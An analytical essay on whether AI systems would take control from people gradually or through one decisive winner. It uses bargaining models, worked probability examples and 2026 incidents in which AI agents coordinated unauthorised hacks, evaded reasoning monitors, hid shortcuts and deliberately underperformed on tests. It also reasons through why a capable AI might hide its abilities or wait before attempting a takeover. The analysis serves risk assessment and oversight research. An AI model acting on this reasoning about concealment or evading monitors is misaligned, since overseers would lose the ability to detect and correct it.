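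Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians and cities because each side has its own to protect. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In the bargaining model, however, a more destructive war increases the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, so the fear of total war might make people more willing to accept a decline in their power.

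### How small shifts can lead to peaceful decline

Suppose there are five rounds instead of two, and the humans' chance of winning a war falls in smaller steps. A war still destroys 20% of the remaining pots, and the winner takes the rest.

| Round | Human chance of winning | Value to people of fighting now | Most that peace could be worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.24 | 2.8 |
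| 3 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Peace can be worth more than fighting in every round. If humans' chance of winning had dropped straight to 20% in the second round and stayed there, peace would have been worth at most 2.44 at the start, compared with 3.6 for fighting, and humans would have attacked immediately.

The smaller steps avoid the war, but people still lose power. By the fifth round people get at most 36% of the pot, even though no AI has attempted a takeover. A shallow curve, or slow progress along a steep one, can therefore lead to a peaceful decline in people's power instead of a war.

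This peace depends on people getting good terms in the later rounds. If they expected the AI to leave them only what they could get by fighting, peace would be worth at most 3.24 at the start, and they would fight. They would also fight if they cared about a longer future. With five more rounds at a 20% chance of winning, fighting at the start is worth 7.2 and peace is worth at most 6.08. Dividing a large loss of power into small steps does little to reassure people who look far enough ahead, but elected governments and companies often don't look that far.

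### Bargaining over the sources of power

In these examples, the odds of winning a fight change regardless of what the two sides agree to. A concession can also change the odds, for example when a government lets AI systems run its power grid. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this with a model in which two states divide territory over many rounds, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds.

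Fearon found that war never happens if the odds of winning change smoothly with territory, provided that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and don't enjoy risk. One state can always demand a slice so small that the other would rather give it up than fight. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, a war would do the state receiving the offers damage worth 5% of everything at stake, and both states value each round at 90% of the one before. Starting from an even split, the state making the offers then takes 0.5% of the territory per round and has all of it after 100 rounds.

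The result depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. If each extra 1% of territory adds only half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning, the same costs lead to a stable 60–40 division. If it adds two points, the state that makes the offers ends up with everything when it starts with more than 45% of the territory, and loses almost everything when it starts with less.

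Fearon's model supports the idea that a side can lose all its power without a war, but in his model a steep curve allows this and a shallow one protects the weaker side. The effect of steepness differs from that of the takeover-odds curve because Fearon's curve measures how the odds respond to what each side holds, while the takeover-odds curve measures how they respond to AI capability. Handing important systems to AI moves the world along Fearon's kind of curve. In the earlier example with Tullock's formula, that curve was steep enough for one side to lose everything. Even a stable division might not last if the AI kept improving.

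Fearon's result, which Goldstein cites as a reason to fear sudden jumps in AI ability, is about whether small concessions have small effects, not about how fast the odds change over time. A smooth but very rapid rise in capability could still cause a war, as in the two-round example. Powell adds that if fighting always destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, only fairly large jumps guarantee a war. If that fraction is 20%, the jump must be at least 25 points.

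Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether an AI may improve itself or whether people may keep an off-switch, because any concession on either would shift power. Fearon's model suggests that people could let an AI improve in small steps without a war, though the steps might add up to a complete loss of control. An off-switch is harder to compromise on, since one that works only some of the time might not protect anyone.

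### What people could still withhold

A peaceful deal can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni examines when trade could prevent this if an AI doesn't care about people at all and gives them resources only in exchange for their help. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. If fighting would do it no harm beyond the loss of their help, it will give up at most the remaining fraction. Trade can therefore keep people as well off as before only while the AI's independence is below 1 minus the share of resources they need. That share is the larger of what would match their old standard of living and what would let them keep doing the work the AI depends on.

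If people need 20% of all resources, an AI that is 70% independent could give them up to 30%, so a good deal is possible. At 90% independence, it would give them at most 10%, which is less than they need. Greater capability doesn't by itself change whether a good deal is possible. An AI that becomes ten times more productive both with and without human help depends on people as much as before. A highly capable AI that can't repair its own data centres might therefore have more reason to trade fairly than a less capable one with its own robots and factories.

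A deal that is good for people might be possible and still not happen. Suppose people need 20% to be as well off as before, but 10% is enough to keep them working. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only 10%, unless they could do better by refusing. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, that would leave them with about 62% of what they had before AI.

Competition between AIs for human help would improve these terms for people, but no AI would offer more than the help is worth to it, and that value falls to zero as AI becomes fully independent. Competition between people would worsen the terms, because groups that can supply the same thing would undercut each other until each got only what it would have had without a deal. Only groups that control something AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would keep their leverage, and everyone else would depend on how those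 groups treated them.

People could also threaten to do damage. If they need 20% of resources and the AI is fully independent, they have to be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. The same amount of damage matters less to a more capable AI. Losing 50 units would take half the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 5% of the output of one that produces 1,000. But a threat to cut off the AI's entire power supply would keep its force as the AI grew, if people could still carry it out.

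### Stopping development while people still can

The two-round example leaves out the option of stopping the AI from getting stronger. If people could hold its chance of winning at 10%, they could get up to 0.92 of the pot in each round, or 1.84 in total. That is better for them than war or any peace that lets the AI's chance rise to 80%.

Mohseni shows that people will halt AI development if they expect it to leave them worse off, even when continuing could benefit both them and the AI. Suppose people now get 0.7 of an output of 1. A more capable AI would produce 3 but leave them only 0.5. They would halt its development, even though both would gain if people got 1 and the AI got 2. A binding promise to divide the output that way would solve the problem, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might later outthink them. Mohseni recommends making such arrangements while people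 can still halt development. But humanity isn't a single decision-maker, and a company that stopped might lose its place to a rival that didn't.

A policy of stopping AI once it passes a certain level of capability also gives the AI a reason to hide what it can do. If continuing is worth 100 to an AI and tests detect concealment 30% of the time, the expected benefit of hiding is 70, so the AI does better by hiding if the downsides are smaller than that. This applies to any AI that values continuing, including one that shares human values, so an AI caught underperforming on purpose isn't necessarily hostile. If AIs hide their capabilities, people may not know when to stop them.

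### Legal rights, trade and being left alone

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes making peace more attractive to AI by letting it make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong it, as companies can. Under current law an AI owns nothing and can't enforce a promise. The proposed rights would let people and AIs make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to far exceed those from war.

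These rights would raise Q in the formula for p*, because the AI could keep what it earned. Repeated trade also gives the AI a reason not to steal, because theft would end the trade. If trade is worth 2 a year to the AI, and it values each year at 90% of the one before, all its future trade is worth 20, so it would lose by stealing something worth 15. If human help becomes less useful and trade is worth only 1 a year, its future trade is worth 10, and it would gain from the same theft.

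Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Mohseni's results suggest that the arrangement could fail before AIs become that capable, once an AI's independence passes the limit for a good deal. Property rights might also speed up a gradual transfer of control, because AIs that own what they earn could buy land, computers and political influence. Rights for AI could therefore reduce the chance of war but increase the chance of a peaceful decline in human control.

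Barnett (2024), in a forum post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, wrote that the proposal matched many of his own views. In a later post, which Mohseni discusses, he argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who only want a comfortable life would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals could leave them alone. The formula for p* supports this. If an AI already had 99.9% of what it could gain from a takeover, and failure would cost it everything, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 99.9%.

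Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without affecting what they have. But an AI that always wants more could outbid them for resources. People may also want the power to correct AI as well as a comfortable life. Even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction that would stop it from achieving them. The more effective the correction, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

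## Which observations would tell the two accounts apart

AI systems will probably keep improving, and companies and governments will probably keep handing them more work. People who expect a gradual loss of control predict this, and so do people who expect a single winner, because the winning AI has to become very capable and get its tools and permissions from somewhere. A new model that outperforms experts, or an army that automates its supply lines, may be alarming, but it doesn't favour either account.

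An observation favours one account over the other only if it is more likely under that account, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid growth in the abilities that matter for AI research. If this finding had a 95% chance under the single-winner account and a 90% chance under the gradual account, it would multiply the odds in favour of the single-winner account by only about 1.06. The ratio also leaves out the possibility that both accounts are wrong and people keep control.

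### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | If one AI or developer is going to win | If control is passing gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading developers as AI does more of the research | Widens, perhaps in secret | Can stay small or close |
| Failed or partial bids for power before any serious one | Few, because the odds jump quickly or the AI waits | Many small ones if some AIs are misaligned and impatient, almost none if all are obedient |
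| Human influence while no AI or developer could win a contest | Stays mostly intact until the seizure | Falls for years |
| Authority that people have given to AI | People can take it back until shortly before the seizure | People take it back less and less often |

If AI systems gain control gradually and then seize the rest, events would match the right-hand column for years and the left-hand column at the end.

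Public rankings put the leading developers within weeks of each other in late 2026, which fits the gradual account slightly better. If the leader's margin grew to many more weeks or months, that would be stronger evidence for a single winner than a narrow margin is against one, because a leader can hide its best models. Even evaluators with private data find the situation hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

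Falling human influence favours the gradual account only if no AI or developer could win a contest for control at the time. The labour share and the studies of chatbot conversations provide evidence about influence, but neither measures the odds of a takeover. It would be more informative if a legislature banned AI from deciding prison sentences and the ban failed because the courts no longer had enough people to do the work. The legislature's decision would then have had no effect even though nobody had overpowered it.

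A single company that replaces its AI with rehired staff is weak evidence for either account, since both allow for early reversals. The trend in how often organisations take authority back from AI is more informative, but a decline could simply mean that AI has become more reliable. The relevant cases are those where the people in charge wanted to take authority back and found that they couldn't.

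### Failed bids for power

A failed takeover attempt would be the most dramatic evidence, but how many to expect depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to the odds of success, and on how long AIs are willing to wait. The table gives the average number of failures before the first success, assuming that each new generation of AI gains one unit of capability on the logistic curve used earlier and that one generation has exactly even odds of success. Once the odds pass a certain level, each generation makes one attempt, until an attempt succeeds.

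| Slope of the curve (k) | AIs try once their odds pass 5% | AIs wait until their odds pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (shallow) | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 4 (steep) | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Impatient AIs on the shallow curve give people three or four warnings on average, in the form of failed attempts to take power. On the steepest curve, their first attempt succeeds half the time. Patient AIs almost never fail, whatever the slope. So if people see no failed attempts, the curve may be steep, the AIs may be patient, or the AIs may not want power at all.

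The example leaves out how people would respond. After one serious attempt, they would probably tighten security or stop development, so there might never be a second. That makes a shallow curve safer, if people notice the first failure and take it seriously.

An AI's patience depends partly on how soon it expects its developer to replace it, unless it would be happy for its successor to take over. Replacing models rapidly could therefore lead to more early failed attempts to take control, though an early attempt could also succeed.

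An example with invented probabilities shows how much the absence of failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a version of the gradual account with a shallow curve and some impatient AIs gives a 70% chance of a visible failed bid by 2030, while a single-winner account with a steep curve gives 20%. If no failed bid has been seen by 2030, the odds shift by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, towards the single-winner account. Someone who started at even odds would now give that account a 73% probability. A visible failure would instead shift the odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 to 1, towards the gradual account.

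The result depends heavily on which version of each account is used. If every AI obeys its owner, people could still lose control gradually, but the chance of a failed bid might be only 5%. Seeing no failed bids would then shift the odds towards the gradual account by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. Failed bids are better evidence about the slope of the curve and how patient AIs are than about which account is right.

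### What counts as a bid for power

Several incidents in 2026 might count as partial bids for power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted several days. According to the website *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI had been testing the agents on computers without internet access, and roughly 700 of the 1,206 agents for which data exist took part. At least 20 considered whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human.

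The incident was deliberate, coordinated and harmful, but it may not have been a bid for power. The site also tracks agents that replaced the target of the test or manipulated logs, which looks more like cheating on an assignment than trying to gain lasting control. The incident is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves to break rules, but weaker evidence that they would do so to gain power.

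Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such cases. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress that this error best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from that statement, as the blogger Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

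The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't establish whether they believed throughout that the targets were simulated, or what they would have done if they hadn't. This matters because an AI that keeps attacking after realising the target is real is much more worrying than one that follows the test's instructions believing the target is simulated.

Anyone using such incidents as evidence should therefore decide in advance what counts. A reasonable test is whether an AI knowingly tried to gain access, money or freedom from oversight that it didn't need for its task and that would have lasted beyond the task. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. METR also found it plausible that agents inside AI companies had the ability and motive to start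 a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's permission. An attempt to start one would fit the definition of a failed bid much better than a hacking test that went wrong.

The response to an incident also changes later evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a wave of misbehaviour, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If fewer incidents follow, the AIs may have become better behaved or better at avoiding notice.

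### Whether warning signs would come first

Alignment researchers disagree about whether people would see trouble before a takeover. Optimists expect a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and with slightly more freedom to act. They think any tendency to pursue hidden goals should also change gradually, so problems that developers miss in the laboratory would appear in the real world while still too small to threaten everyone. They find a takeover without warning implausible because it would require a model that cared about almost nothing but takeover, regarded later models as allies, and kept quiet for several generations so that one of them could win.

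Pessimists reply that an AI smart enough to take over would also be smart enough not to try too soon. They argue that AIs could reliably hide their intentions at a lower level of capability than they would need to take over together. Researchers can study only the schemers they catch, which will mostly be too weak to hide well. If AIs can reliably hide their intentions from the sixth generation and could take over in the tenth, a safety method tested on the fifth has to keep working for five more generations with little chance to check it. When a model is just starting to hide its intentions, a method that appears to fix it may only have made it slightly better at hiding. An intelligence explosion would also leave researchers little time to find out.

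Optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about how far apart the two levels of capability are and how patient the AIs will be between them. An optimist can accept that scheming and cooperation between AIs are especially hard to study, and that AI systems throughout the world's infrastructure could do unlimited damage if they all turned on people at once. A pessimist can accept that researchers will probably be able to study some real schemers in advance, but fear that companies will do it badly or in a hurry.

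The incidents of 2026 support the optimists to some extent, because AI systems misbehaved conspicuously long before any of them could have taken over the world. But pessimists also expect conspicuous misbehaviour from AIs that can't yet hide it well. The evidence would clearly favour the optimists only if people kept catching new kinds of misbehaviour in models that were very good at concealment, and it is hard to tell how much misbehaviour goes undetected.

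### Why silence is weak evidence

The 2.7 to 1 shift in the odds depends on people noticing failed bids as often as each account predicts. If monitors miss half of those bids, the chance of seeing one falls to 35% under one account and 10% under the other, and seeing none shifts the odds by only 0.9/0.65, or about 1.4 to 1.

AIs may also hide their ability on purpose. Mohseni argues that a highly capable AI, aligned or not, has a reason to do this if it would lose little by doing so and people would otherwise halt it. The proof also requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, because if they were common, people might assume that an apparently weak AI was pretending and halt it anyway.

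Under these conditions, tests reveal very little. If 5% of new models are dangerously capable and tests catch 30% of those that hide it, a model that passes still has a 3.6% chance of being dangerously capable. The proof assumes that AIs understand the consequences of the test and want to continue. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which shows that models can do this but not how often they would choose to. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

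Even imperfect concealment can weaken the evidence from tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with its November 2026 models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder.

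That is plausible, but a model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Mowshowitz also accepts that monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions. A monitor that can check actions has a better chance of noticing a bid for power than one that relies on what the model writes.

Google found out by accident that training can make bad behaviour less visible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

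Gemini used those shortcuts to get through a task, so the result isn't evidence that it wanted power. It does show that hidden misbehaviour can rise while visible misbehaviour falls, even when neither the developer nor the model intended this. A company that penalised every small bid for power it saw could end up with fewer warnings without reducing the number of AIs that wanted power.

### What outside reviewers could conclude

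Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Part of the argument treats experience with earlier models as evidence that the current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. This part relies on not having seen such misalignment before, so it works only if the earlier models weren't hiding anything. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, that they might recognise tests more often, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. A sudden change would make past experience a poor guide to the next model.

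The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in February 2026 to low in August.

METR's researchers agreed with the August rating, but not with much of the reasoning behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

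The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither. METR (2026) had already warned about one of the underlying problems in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which pointed out that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the results of alignment tests.

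If AIs are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the lack of serious takeover attempts so far is very weak evidence about the future. A weak AI has poor odds of taking over, so we would expect no serious attempt whether those odds later rise steeply or gradually with capability, and whether the AI is patient, obedient or simply weak. Limited capability also provides less reassurance with every improvement in the models. A lack of attempts by AIs that could plausibly succeed would be far more informative, but by then it might be too late to act on that evidence.

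### Measurements that could help

Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify properly. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Publishing it matters because experts can interpret the same data differently. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

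Companies could start by searching old records again. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that turned up in August while staff were gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

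The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another incident of this kind. But the search was for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that quietly weakened a safety test without going online. Claude was also checking the work of Claude models, and it might share their blind spots or choose not to report an incident. A second search by a different company's AI, with human checks on a random sample, would be better evidence.

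Companies could also keep their retired models and test them again as methods improve. If researchers in 2028 found that a 2026 model had dangerous skills it never showed, they would have to give less weight to the absence of incidents in the years between. They would still need to work out whether the model had hidden those skills or the original testers had failed to bring them out. If repeated audits found nothing, the absence of incidents would become better evidence.

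Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI still needs people to supply labour, chips and power, alongside tests of capability. An average across the supply chain could be misleading. For example, if people stopped working, AI might be able to keep 60% of its power supply, 40% of its data-centre maintenance and 10% of its chip production going. The average is 37%, but if AI needs all three in fixed proportions, its output would eventually fall to 10%.

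Existing chips would keep working for years, so investigators would need separate estimates of how well an AI could manage without human help for a month, a year and a decade. A steady fall in dependence on people across the economy, while every AI still had poor odds of winning a fight, would favour the gradual account. The decisive-advantage account would be favoured if one developer's AI became nearly self-sufficient long before anyone else's.

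Institutions could also test whether they can take authority back. A power company might run part of its grid without AI for a day, under safe conditions, and a government office might process a week of benefit claims by hand. They could record how long it took to restore normal service, how many mistakes people made and how many staff still knew what to do. If they repeated the exercise each year and recovery time rose from two days to three weeks over a few years, people would be losing the ability to reverse their decisions, even if every AI had behaved perfectly.

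An AI planning to seize power later could give up control without resistance in every one of these drills, so a successful drill would show only that people still had the skills and equipment to manage without it. The drills would also have to include systems that institutions find inconvenient to switch off. If a government refused to run a drill because a day without AI would be too dangerous or expensive, that refusal would be evidence that it had handed over more control than it could easily take back.
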